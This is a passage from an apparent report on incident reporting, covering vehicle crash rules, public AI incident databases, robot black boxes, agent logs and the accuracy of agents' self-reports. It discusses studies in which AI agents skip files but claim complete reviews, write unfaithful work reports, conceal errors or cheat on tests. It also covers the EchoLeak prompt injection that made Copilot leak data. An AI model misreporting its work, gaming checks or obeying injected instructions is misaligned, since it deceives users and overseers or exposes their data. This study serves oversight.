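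Because the reporting deadline starts only when a company has notice of a crash, companies can reduce their duties by monitoring their vehicles less closely. The order requires them to report new information they receive, but not to look for it. It would be unfair to punish a carmaker for failing to report a crash it had no means of discovering, but an additional rule could require companies with connected vehicles to search their data at fixed intervals and tell the regulator when the search fails. A later section describes similar delays between an event and its discovery at AI laboratories.

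### California's disengagement reports

California tried to measure risk before a crash occurred. Under rules that took effect in 2014, companies testing automated vehicles with a human safety driver had to report their mileage and their disengagements every year. A disengagement was a switch from automated to manual driving because the technology had failed or because safety required the human to take over at once. These reports included the mileage needed to calculate rates and events that did not involve a crash, both of which are missing from the federal order.

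Journalists and investors used disengagement reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The ranking depended heavily on how each company applied the definition of a disengagement. For example, safety drivers at two firms might each take control 100 times in 100,000 miles. If one firm replays every case in a simulator and reports only the 5 in which it concludes that the car would have behaved unsafely, it publishes a figure of 20,000 miles per disengagement. If the other reports all 100, its figure is 1,000, although the two firms' cars may drive equally well.

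Test routes also distorted the disengagement figures. A company could improve its result by driving on quiet suburban roads, where it would learn less. Even a uniform definition of disengagement would have given managers a reason to discourage safety drivers from taking over in doubtful situations, which is when the public needs them to. Kyle Vogt, then a senior executive at Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagements did not meaningfully indicate whether a vehicle was ready for commercial use, and Waymo made a similar criticism.

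The companies had an interest in discrediting an unflattering measure, but their criticism was sound. A disengagement depends on a person's judgement that something might have gone wrong, and then on a company's judgement about whether the person was right. Whether an airbag deployed doesn't depend on such judgements, so the events reported under the federal order are easier to compare, though they are reported only after a crash. Disengagement reports could still help engineers understand a particular failure, as long as nobody uses the totals to rank companies.

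### Burden and public misunderstanding

Carmakers have objected to the federal order since it began. Their trade association, Auto Innovators (2021), asked NHTSA for clarifications within days of the order's publication and was still listing unresolved points that November. Commenters later argued that the one-day deadline brought no meaningful benefit and made inaccurate reports more likely. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Tesla faces new federal probe into delayed accident reporting*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the industry had complained that reporting was "way too expensive", but that his department had simplified the reports and kept them because they helped it monitor road safety.

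Filing the reports costs companies a modest amount, by NHTSA's estimates. The agency expects 9,574 reports and updates a year and estimates that each takes two hours of work by engineers, managers and lawyers, at a cost of about $253. The total is about $2.4 million a year, or an average of roughly $23,000 for each of the 106 companies, although some file far more reports than others. This excludes the cost of building systems to detect crashes. The industry association and the Texas Department of Transportation were among those who questioned the estimates. NHTSA acknowledged that complex incidents take longer but said that many reports contain straightforward information.

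The complaint that the reports mislead the public is stronger. Reuters, citing people familiar with the thinking of Tesla executives, reported in 2024 that the executives considered NHTSA's presentation of the data misleading to consumers. A company that detects nearly all its crashes looks worse in the data than one that detects few. NHTSA warns against such comparisons on the same page as the data, but a newspaper headline may give only the number of crashes.

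Safety advocates point to the same defects but want mandatory reporting to continue. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised the 2025 amendment for excluding some crashes and doing little about underreporting. Consumer Reports (2026) supported another three years of mandatory reports as essential to oversight of a changing technology. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, was among those who commented on the publication or accuracy of the data. NHTSA promised to consider presenting the reports in ways that would help the public review them.

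The industry objects that crash reporting is burdensome and that the counts are misleading. Companies could reduce the burden by reporting less, but that would make the public record harder to interpret. They could correct the misleading counts by adding mileage, road types and information about how they detect crashes, but that would be more work. The extra work seems worthwhile for driverless fleets, whose operators already collect most of this information. For Level 2 cars, mileage alone would not be enough, because a carmaker that fails to detect most of its crashes would appear safe even if it counted its miles accurately.

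Even complete crash reports would leave out some dangerous behaviour. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA warned developers that driverless vehicles had shown "a clear pattern" of interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. A taxi that delays an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed, so the order does not require its operator to report the event, and NHTSA had to learn of the pattern in other ways.

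## Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents collect published accounts of harm involving AI systems. Their editors rely mostly on news stories, so they can include incidents that the companies responsible never reported. Sean McGregor started the best-known database, the AI Incident Database (AIID), in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor recalls starting it because companies kept repeating the same mistakes and had no shared record to learn from. Three others are the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, and AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC).

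### How an event gets in

Anyone can send the AIID a link to a news article, court filing or other public document. An editor attaches the document to the existing entry for the event, or creates a new entry if there isn't one. In the AIID's terms, the document is a report and the event is an incident. On 13 October 2025 the database had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or about 4.4 reports per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

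AIAAIC also takes submissions from the public. Its editors judge each one by its relevance, impact, credibility and volume, then classify, summarise and publish it in an online spreadsheet. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) counted more than 1,100 entries in July 2023, but that total includes controversies as well as incidents. The OECD's monitor detects incidents by tracking reports of harm in reputable news media.

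The databases define an incident differently, as Sidhu and colleagues show.

| Database | What counts as an incident | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | Included |
| OECD monitor | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Not incidents; the OECD calls potential harms hazards |
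| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Included |

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines near harm narrowly, requiring that something outside the system prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is normally a product error or an "issue", the AIID's term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

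### Sorting incidents by harm and by cause

Two of the classification schemes concern harm. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which people usually cannot observe directly. The other, from MIT, has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

A second MIT scheme classifies events by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and when they happened. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses both MIT schemes. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme is more technical. It records what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and marks each of these as known or only potential.

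Applying these schemes by hand takes a lot of work. By 2024, annotators had classified 214 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents by CSET's scheme and 188 by Goals, Methods, and Failures, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Clearer definitions reduced disagreement between CSET's annotators but did not eliminate it. Abraham and colleagues instead used a language model to apply the two MIT schemes to every AIID incident.

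No classification scheme suits every incident. A deepfake used in a fraud, for example, may come from software that worked as designed, so there is no technical failure to classify.

### One crash in two records

The AIID and the federal crash register both cover the Cruise accident of October 2023, described in the previous section. Abraham and colleagues cite the title of the AIID entry, in which the taxi "reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian 20 feet". Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

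The NHTSA form describes the vehicle and the collision, which helps engineers looking for similar crashes. The AIID has fields for the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the system involved, so readers can find other incidents involving the same company. When new facts emerge, a company sends NHTSA an updated report, while an AIID editor adds another source to the existing incident.

Sources on a single AIID incident can differ too. When a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline reported that 54 workers were treated and another that 24 were sent to hospital. Both figures may be right, since not everyone who needs treatment goes to hospital, but a researcher who counts victims from headlines could more than double the count for this incident by using the first figure instead of the second. Keeping several reports lets readers notice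 such differences. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AIID, points out that it also makes an incident easier to find, because each journalist uses different words.

### When several reports are one incident

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a later lawsuit, recall or apology as part of the original incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates, the regulator's notice counts as another report on the same incident.

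Repeated failures are harder to count. The AIID uses the term "variant" for a separate event that involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. But news stories often lack the technical details needed to tell two crashes apart, and some describe many crashes at once. One of the 13 incidents that volunteers submitted to the AIID in May and June 2023 concerned a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which by then covered more than 736 reported crashes, according to Dixon and Frase. A chatbot with millions of users could repeat an error thousands of times and still have only one entry.

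Other rules can raise the count. An editor may create one incident entry for a disinformation campaign and another for a video within it, if the video had its own victim or consequences. The two entries are linked, but anyone who adds up incidents will count the video twice.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a program meant to speed up the matching of reports to incidents. The program converts the text of each report and each incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the incidents by how similar their numbers are to the report's. The data were 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from an October 2024 snapshot of the AIID. The program ranked the right incident among the top three for 98.2% of the test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search. When it was given only the report's title, the figure was 77.2%.

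An editor would still have to choose among the three. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test was easier than the editor's job and did not show whether the program can recognise a new event. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that similarly worded reports can describe incidents with different causes. For example, two articles about the same car model braking suddenly may describe separate crashes.

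### When an incident starts and ends

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the algorithm first influenced decisions. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care. The AIID has a single entry for the scandal, although an editor could argue that each family suffered a separate incident.

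The AI Incident Database gives each incident one date so that researchers can put entries in chronological order. Editors use the date of the harmful event or, for a long episode, the first known harm. If they can establish neither, they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of a news article. A rise in entries for a given month may therefore partly reflect when lawyers filed lawsuits or journalists published articles.

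Many submissions to the AI Incident Database (AIID) are warnings that describe no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that a backlog of these had built up in the review queue two years after the database launched. Editors now file such warnings as issues.

### Recording an alleged cause

AIID editors decide whether AI was involved by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The AI need not be the only cause. An incident in which a lawyer files a motion citing court cases invented by a chatbot clearly counts. YouTube's alleged promotion of election fraud videos to people who already doubted the result is a harder case, because nobody can observe what those viewers would have believed otherwise.

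Editors do not decide which side is right. They use words such as "allegedly" in titles and keep them after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may have to reclassify the entry or remove it.

Better access to companies, including through compulsory reporting, would answer some of these questions but still leave some causes unknown. Paeth and colleagues point out that the developer may not know how a customer changed the system, and that logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed.

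### What the news leaves out

The AIID and AIAAIC take most of their material from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Atherton and McGregor expect this reliance to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English, and to miss harm inside private organisations and harm that looks like ordinary administration.

When the accounting firm from the first section restores its deleted invoices within the hour, the incident might well meet the AIID's definition of near harm. But journalists are unlikely to hear of it, whereas a similar mistake at a famous bank might produce twenty articles.

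Harm spread thinly over many people is also hard to record. If a recommendation system makes a million people slightly more hostile to their neighbours, no single person has a story to tell a reporter. The AIID accepts incidents of harm to society, but Paeth and colleagues find them the hardest to analyse and compare.

### Do rising counts mean rising harm?

The AIID grew from 547 incidents in September 2023 to 1,200 in October 2025. The growth may reflect more harm, but people also used AI more, and journalists may have covered it more closely. The figures in the next table are invented.

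| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the system | 1 million | 3 million |
| Harmful events | 100 | 150 |
| Share that reaches the database | 10% | 20% |
| Database entries | 10 | 30 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 100 | 50 |

Legislators and users both need more information than the number of entries in an incident database. For example, entries could triple while the number of harmful events rises by half and the risk per use falls by half. A legislator worried about the number of victims would then see things getting worse, while a user deciding whether to trust the system would see them getting better.

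Abraham and colleagues borrowed methods from public health, where officials have to act on incomplete counts of disease. They proposed six phases for a type of AI harm: no known cases, rare cases, rapid expansion, persistent without effective controls, persistent but controlled, and rare again because controls work. To identify a harm's phase, they estimated how late reports arrive, adjusted the monthly counts for how much people used the technology, and tried to account for media attention. They then used statistical models to look for lasting changes in the adjusted counts.

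The approach was tried on automated vehicles because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and mileage. The AI Incident Database never had more than four such incidents in a month, while the state's Department of Motor Vehicles recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly figures were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation either.

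Abraham and colleagues also assigned each month a phase, once from the AIID and once from the state's data. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for complete agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

The comparison has some weaknesses. The AIID series included Tesla crashes and accidents outside California, which the state's records do not cover, so news coverage may not explain the whole mismatch. The paper also counts 85 months of overlap, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to estimate risk from the AIID alone.

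Monthly AIID incidents stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data do not show that the vehicles became safer.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should decide the phase, using the models as one source of evidence. To illustrate this, they read the AIID reports for signs of where companies were operating. They found Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and its withdrawal after the crash in 2023. This helps explain changes in exposure, but the researchers interpreted the reports themselves and did not run a blind test with an independent panel.

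For deepfakes, the study had no official count to check against. It examined 296 incidents and found a lasting rise in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. To approximate use, it took the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. That number is weak evidence of how many deepfakes people made or how much they used commercial tools. The rise still appeared when the researchers changed the model's settings, but those checks all relied on the same eight programs.

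Readers may overlook such caveats. An AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale.

### What a report form can ask for

The OECD and CSET have each proposed a standard set of information for incident reports, and the European Commission has its own template, which a later section covers. The OECD's framework has 29 criteria and is meant for use across countries and sectors. CSET's 2025 proposal starts from the OECD's definition of an incident but also covers near misses. Because a near miss causes no harm, the form would need a field for how severe the harm could have been.

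According to Sidhu and colleagues' summary, CSET asks for five kinds of information. The table lists them with a rough estimate of what a company could supply within days.

| Information | Often available within days | Likely to need an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | What happened and whether it was a near miss | Whether the same failure has occurred elsewhere |
| Nature and severity of harm | Visible injuries and direct losses | Intangible harm and later consequences |
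| Technical data | Product name and, if logged, model version | Why the system failed |
| People and organisations affected | Those who complained | Those who do not know they were affected |
| Context | Where and for what purpose someone used the system | Which permissions, safeguards or decisions contributed |

Someone harmed by a chatbot can describe the conversation but probably does not know the model version or the instructions the deployer added. Members of the public who submit a report to the AIID are asked mainly for a source and its date, and editors do most of the classification.

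### CSET's three channels

Dixon and Frase proposed combining three kinds of reporting in the United States. Companies would have to report certain incidents, depending on the type and scale of harm and the company's role, and could report others voluntarily. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own channel, designed with particular attention to the people biased systems harm most. All three kinds of report would include the same minimum set of information, and an independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

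Mandatory, voluntary and public reporting are each meant to catch what the others miss. In healthcare, voluntary reporting had produced few reports, and researchers could not compare the figures. A mandate covers only the harms that lawmakers thought of, so voluntary and public reports are more likely to reveal new ones. Public reports alone leave gaps because nobody is obliged to send them. The proposal openly acknowledges this weakness of the AIID, even though Frase sat on the board of the organisation behind the database.

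Dixon and Frase are more optimistic about mandatory reporting than the evidence on medicines justifies. They cite higher reporting rates where reporting is compulsory, but Swiss health professionals reported only a small share of the serious drug reactions the law required them to report. Three channels would also produce duplicates, since a company, a victim and a newspaper might each describe the same event. Someone would have to match their accounts, as AIID editors do now. A shared incident number, like those for software vulnerabilities, would help only if all three knew it.

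### Detail or numbers

A longer form gives investigators more detail but may discourage people from filing. Suppose a one-page form brings in 1,000 reports, 10% of which identify the model version and the conditions of use, while a five-page form brings in 300, 60% of which do. The long form then yields 180 reports suitable for studying causes, compared with 100 from the short one, but it leaves 700 fewer reports for someone looking for new kinds of harm.

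Different reporters could get different forms. The public could describe what happened in a few fields, and a company could file a brief notice at once and add the cause after examining its logs. Abraham and colleagues want reports within 24 hours for the most severe incidents and 15 days for the mildest. They also want details such as the model's size, its training data and whether anyone had audited it before release. A company may know the first two immediately, but waiting to collect everything would defeat the purpose of a 24-hour deadline.

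Filling in even a well-designed form would still carry legal risk. McGregor writes that the network of company and government databases he hoped for has not appeared, and he blames fear of liability. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid describing them as harm.

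McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. That could make a company's own products safer, but other developers would not learn what went wrong. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where companies and officials already have experience sharing information. If a government collected reports only of security incidents, such as hijacked chatbots, it would miss other harms, such as families being wrongly accused of fraud.

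## Logs kept and errors admitted by AI systems themselves

Some researchers would rather have AI systems record their own errors than rely on outside descriptions in newspapers and company forms. Systems usually do this by keeping a log, but a language model can also write an account of its work, including what went wrong. These accounts are quicker to read than logs, but experiments in 2026 found that they are often inaccurate.

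### A flight recorder for robots

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield of Bristol Robotics Lab and Marina Jirotka of Oxford proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. They argued that investigators would need continuous records of a robot's sensors and internal state to find out how and why it caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) extends the idea to robots that apply ethical rules. It predicts that a record of the robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision.

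In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots designed to interact with people. The recorder first stores the robot's name, its manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person. It then adds operational records, for which the draft suggests these intervals:

| What the robot records | Suggested interval |
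|---|---|
| Motor positions, battery level and short-range sensor readings | 2 seconds |
| Still images from the camera | 10 seconds |
| A user's commands and the robot's replies | Whenever they occur |

When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. At the suggested intervals, a robot makes 36 routine records a minute, so a recorder with room for 400 records would keep about the last 11 minutes. If the robot injured someone and then kept working for 15 minutes, the recorder would overwrite its records of the injury.

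The draft also requires less than the 2017 prediction assumed. Its field for each decision and the reason for it is optional, as are those for sensors, motors and images. A valid operational record needs little more than the time and a checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents and used to detect changes. The simple checksum specified in the draft helps detect accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate changes, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new code to match.

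Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to answer the question "Why did you just do that?", but note that answering would require a robot to read its own recorder, which would break the one-way rule.

The draft sets the format of the data but leaves open who may read it, although its expected users are investigators, designers and operators. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, treats accident investigators and ordinary users as separate audiences with different needs. Access is sensitive because the recorder may hold images and sound from someone's home.

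### What an agent's log has to contain

A robot moves continuously, so its recorder has to take samples. But a software agent works in separate steps, such as opening a file or sending a request to a website, and its developer can record all of them. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan describe the records an investigator would need to distinguish between the three groups of causes described in the first section.

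| Record | Causes it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| The developer's standing instructions to the model, logs from the software that connects the model to its tools, and a history of changes to the system | System factors, such as a missing filter or a faulty update |
| The user's request, the web pages and files the agent read, and the tools and permissions it had | Contextual factors, such as a vague request or excessive access |
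| The model's written reasoning, actions and replies, with times | All three groups, including cognitive errors such as overlooking a file or misreading an instruction |

A conversation transcript can show an error without showing what in the system caused it. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the model began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the flattery. An outside investigator would have needed the history of changes to form the same suspicion.

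Even a complete log of an agent's steps can omit something that happened earlier or elsewhere. If an agent buys the wrong goods through a web browser, an investigator may need to know what was already in the shopping basket or which settings the user had accepted in a previous session. The model's written reasoning can help explain a choice, but it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

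Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose that incident reports contain the exact version of the system, basic facts about its tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the full records and give them to investigators on request. For severe cases, investigators might also get supervised access to the model to try to recreate the event.

EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much fuller records would add. The public notices support a rough analysis. Copilot's software failed to filter the email or block the leak (system factors), and Copilot had access to an inbox where an outsider could place instructions (a contextual factor). The cognitive error has two possible explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have recognized them as malicious and followed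 them anyway.

The two explanations would probably call for different repairs. In the first case, Microsoft might separate untrusted text from users' requests more clearly, and in the second, it might train the model to refuse such instructions. A vulnerability record does not include the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning or its output, all of which an investigator would need to choose between the explanations. It also lacks documentation of the defences before and after the repair, which would help to show how much risk remained.

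### An incident history for each system

People can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its maintenance and incident history. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose similar identifiers for AI systems, which would give buyers and users some of the product history that most reporting schemes leave out.

Each ID would identify both the system and the "instance", which for a chatbot is roughly one user's chat session. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that it should link to three things:

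- the system card, in which the developer describes the system and its tests
- a database of incidents involving that system
- the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created

The incident history could cover every version of a product, one version, one user, or one version in a particular setting, such as all incidents involving hospitals and the GPT-4 version of 9 April 2024. The accounting firm in the first section would want the history of the version it was about to buy. The history of a single instance would be of little use to it, because most chat sessions are too short to build up a record. Chan and colleagues expect instance histories to become more useful as agents start to run for long periods.

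IDs could also link complaints about the same agent. Suppose an agent malfunctions and floods several discussion sites with messages. Each site can block the agent, but none can see what it is doing elsewhere. If all the sites report its ID to the company that runs it, the company can connect the complaints and shut the agent down.

A user could easily escape a bad history by copying the contents of an old session into a new one, which would start with a clean record. The linked information can also be out of date. For example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card. As with crash reports, a buyer would also need usage figures to interpret the number of incidents.

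Chan and colleagues describe three forms of fraud. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures would help against some of these attacks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an attacker could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users. People who run a model on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions.

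### Where logs fall short

Agents produce far more records than people can read. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and take 300 steps on each, logging three million entries. At five seconds per entry, reading one day's logs would take about 4,170 hours, which is an eight-hour workday for more than 500 people.

Companies therefore depend on automated monitors, but in a study of cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), people reported 38.3% of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues add that when harm is spread thinly, developers may depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

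An investigator may not be able to repeat a logged failure. The same request can produce a different answer unless the investigator has the same model version and settings, including the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. Web pages may have changed since the agent read them, so the log needs to include the content the model received. The hardware can matter too. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that moving a training run to a different graphics chip could change a model's output from the first step.

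Someone may also alter the log. A company can make this harder by storing the log where the agent cannot write to it freely and by including in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later change to an entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. Neither measure helps if the company omits an event or records the wrong model from the start. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI systems in use and found commercial technology behind 15 of them. That assessment assumes the deployer cooperates, but Ansari notes that a deployer might lie about which model it is running.

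The records of a single incident may be split among several companies. Chan and colleagues imagine a criminal whose agent creates other agents through several AI companies and has them make scam calls. The telephone company holds records of the calls, and each AI company holds the logs of the agents it ran. Linked IDs would help the police trace the calls to the criminal, unless one of the AI companies did not use IDs. Evidence can be split even when only one agent is involved. OpenAI's Operator agent used a browser supplied by OpenAI, so the company could record what happened in it. If an agent works on a user's own computer, some of the evidence stays there.

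Privacy limits how long companies should keep logs. In 2025, according to Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some business customers under which they normally stored nothing. If the accounting firm's agent deleted invoices in January and nobody noticed until the tax return in April, a 30-day log would no longer exist.

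Longer storage would preserve more evidence but expose more private conversations to leaks and legal demands. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve user chats in the New York Times's copyright case against it. Users who had never heard of the case could therefore lose control over how long their chats were kept. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan suggest storing logs for a short period by default, and for longer after an incident or where agents do riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. The EU's AI Act has its own rules on keeping logs, which a later section covers.

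### What agents leave out of their reports

When an agent finishes a long task, it usually writes a summary, and many users read nothing else. If the summary omits an error, the log may still contain it, but those users have no reason to check.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether AI agents accurately report what they have reviewed. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each task's files were small enough for every model to process together. The instructions asked the agent to explain what its review had covered, and software then checked the transcript to see which files the agent had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened even if the agent had seen only one line unique to it.

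| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looked at every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Agent skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |
| Total | 1,140 | 100% |

Agents skipped files in 774 runs and gave a misleading account in 622 (80.4%) of them. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When Grok-4.6 skipped files, its account usually omitted this, while Claude Opus 5 either disclosed the gap or wrongly claimed to have read everything.

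Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the wording of the reports and may have misclassified some. The tasks also covered only one kind of work.

Reports from real projects have similar faults. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from conversations between software developers and coding agents with the agents' earlier actions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to check that a feature was fully working. The agent answered that all ten tasks were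 complete, but the developer then got an error because the database lacked a necessary column.

According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the problems in those sessions. That figure is a share of known problems, while the 37.24% is a share of all the reports sampled, so comparing them does not show a rise or fall.

These errors take up time even when the user notices them. Yang and colleagues found that when a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the mistake, resolving the error took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time. These averages exclude users who never challenged a false claim.

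### Unrecognised errors and concealed ones

An agent may fail to report an error because it did not detect it, and better checking would help with that. It may also detect an error and not report it. Addressing this requires training that makes disclosure more likely, and a monitor that does not rely on the agent's word.

In a case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent seems to have made an error without recognising it. The agent changed a program so that it would create missing database tables, and told the user that the tables would now exist. It did make the change, but the program still discarded every command to create a table because each began with a comment. The agent discovered this only when it re-examined the code after the user reported the same error again.

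The skipped files are harder to interpret. The record of which files the agent had opened was in the text available to the model, but the model may not have used it when writing the report. Smyth and colleagues therefore counted any claim that the transcript contradicted, without trying to establish intent.

Feng and colleagues studied how training affects whether a model admits failure. In their main task, a small language model had to combine four numbers to reach a target. For example, it could reach 24 by multiplying 1, 2, 3 and 4. They started with a model that already admitted many of its failures, then trained it further with rewards for correct answers only. They repeated this training 20 times with different random choices.

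The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the arithmetic problems, but they differed far more in how often they admitted failure. One admitted 25.7% of its failures and another 90.3%. In a separate test, ten runs that continued from the same half-trained model ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and most were much narrower. A much larger model, instructed to report failures, also varied widely between training runs.

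Inserting a paragraph break made the model's admissions more consistent, because it had learned to begin its reports after one, but telling it that its answer was wrong did not. This suggests that the layout of an answer can affect disclosure as much as evidence of failure does. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show whether a model that reported no error had recognised its mistake.

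A developer who tests one version of a model for candour cannot assume that the next will be equally candid, even if it performs just as well. Feng and colleagues made disclosure more consistent by penalising the model when its failed answers differed too much from those of the starting model. This reduced the share of problems that the smaller models solved, while the larger models tested improved slightly.

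Another approach is to reward models for admitting errors. OpenAI's "confessions" experiments, published in December 2025, trained a model to write a separate report on its own conduct and rewarded it for honesty in that report. Keeping this reward separate from the reward for the model's answer matters, because lowering the answer's reward whenever the model admits a fault creates an incentive not to admit faults. But the honesty reward can improve only the reporting of errors that the model can recognise.

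### Confessions to faults a model does not have

Models can also confess too readily. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test of several models for traits nobody had trained them to have, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to each of four traits in 17.5% to 20% of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of these confessions may have been partly true, since language models sometimes invent citations without being trained to.

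Other false confessions are easier to identify. In experiments described in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers implanted specific faults in some models and kept another as a control. The control also confessed in detail to aims such as increasing user engagement and collecting data, but the details came largely from the question. Among the models with implanted faults, confession rates varied greatly with the fault and the wording of the prompt.

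*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) evaluates a method for making models describe their own hidden behaviour. When the method failed, the model usually named a specific behaviour that it did not have. For an auditor, this is worse than no answer because it misdirects the investigation.

False alarms become a burden when errors are rare, because they can outnumber correct reports. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks and makes an error in 500 of them. If it reports 20% of those errors, it produces 100 correct reports and leaves 400 errors unreported. If it also wrongly reports an error in 2% of the other 9,500 tasks, it adds 190 false reports, and only about a third of the 290 reports are correct.

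False alarms can also distort training. *hacktrace* (2026) compares two ways of penalising a coding model for cheating, using either the model's own reports or a separate detector. Higher scores meant larger penalties. Honest solutions that passed the tests received an average score of 0.30 from the self-reports and 0.007 from the detector, so the model lost much more credit for honest work under self-reporting. Self-reports still had some value, since after longer training cheating was about equally rare under both methods, at 0.8% with self-reports and 1.0% with the detector.

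### Checking the report against the log

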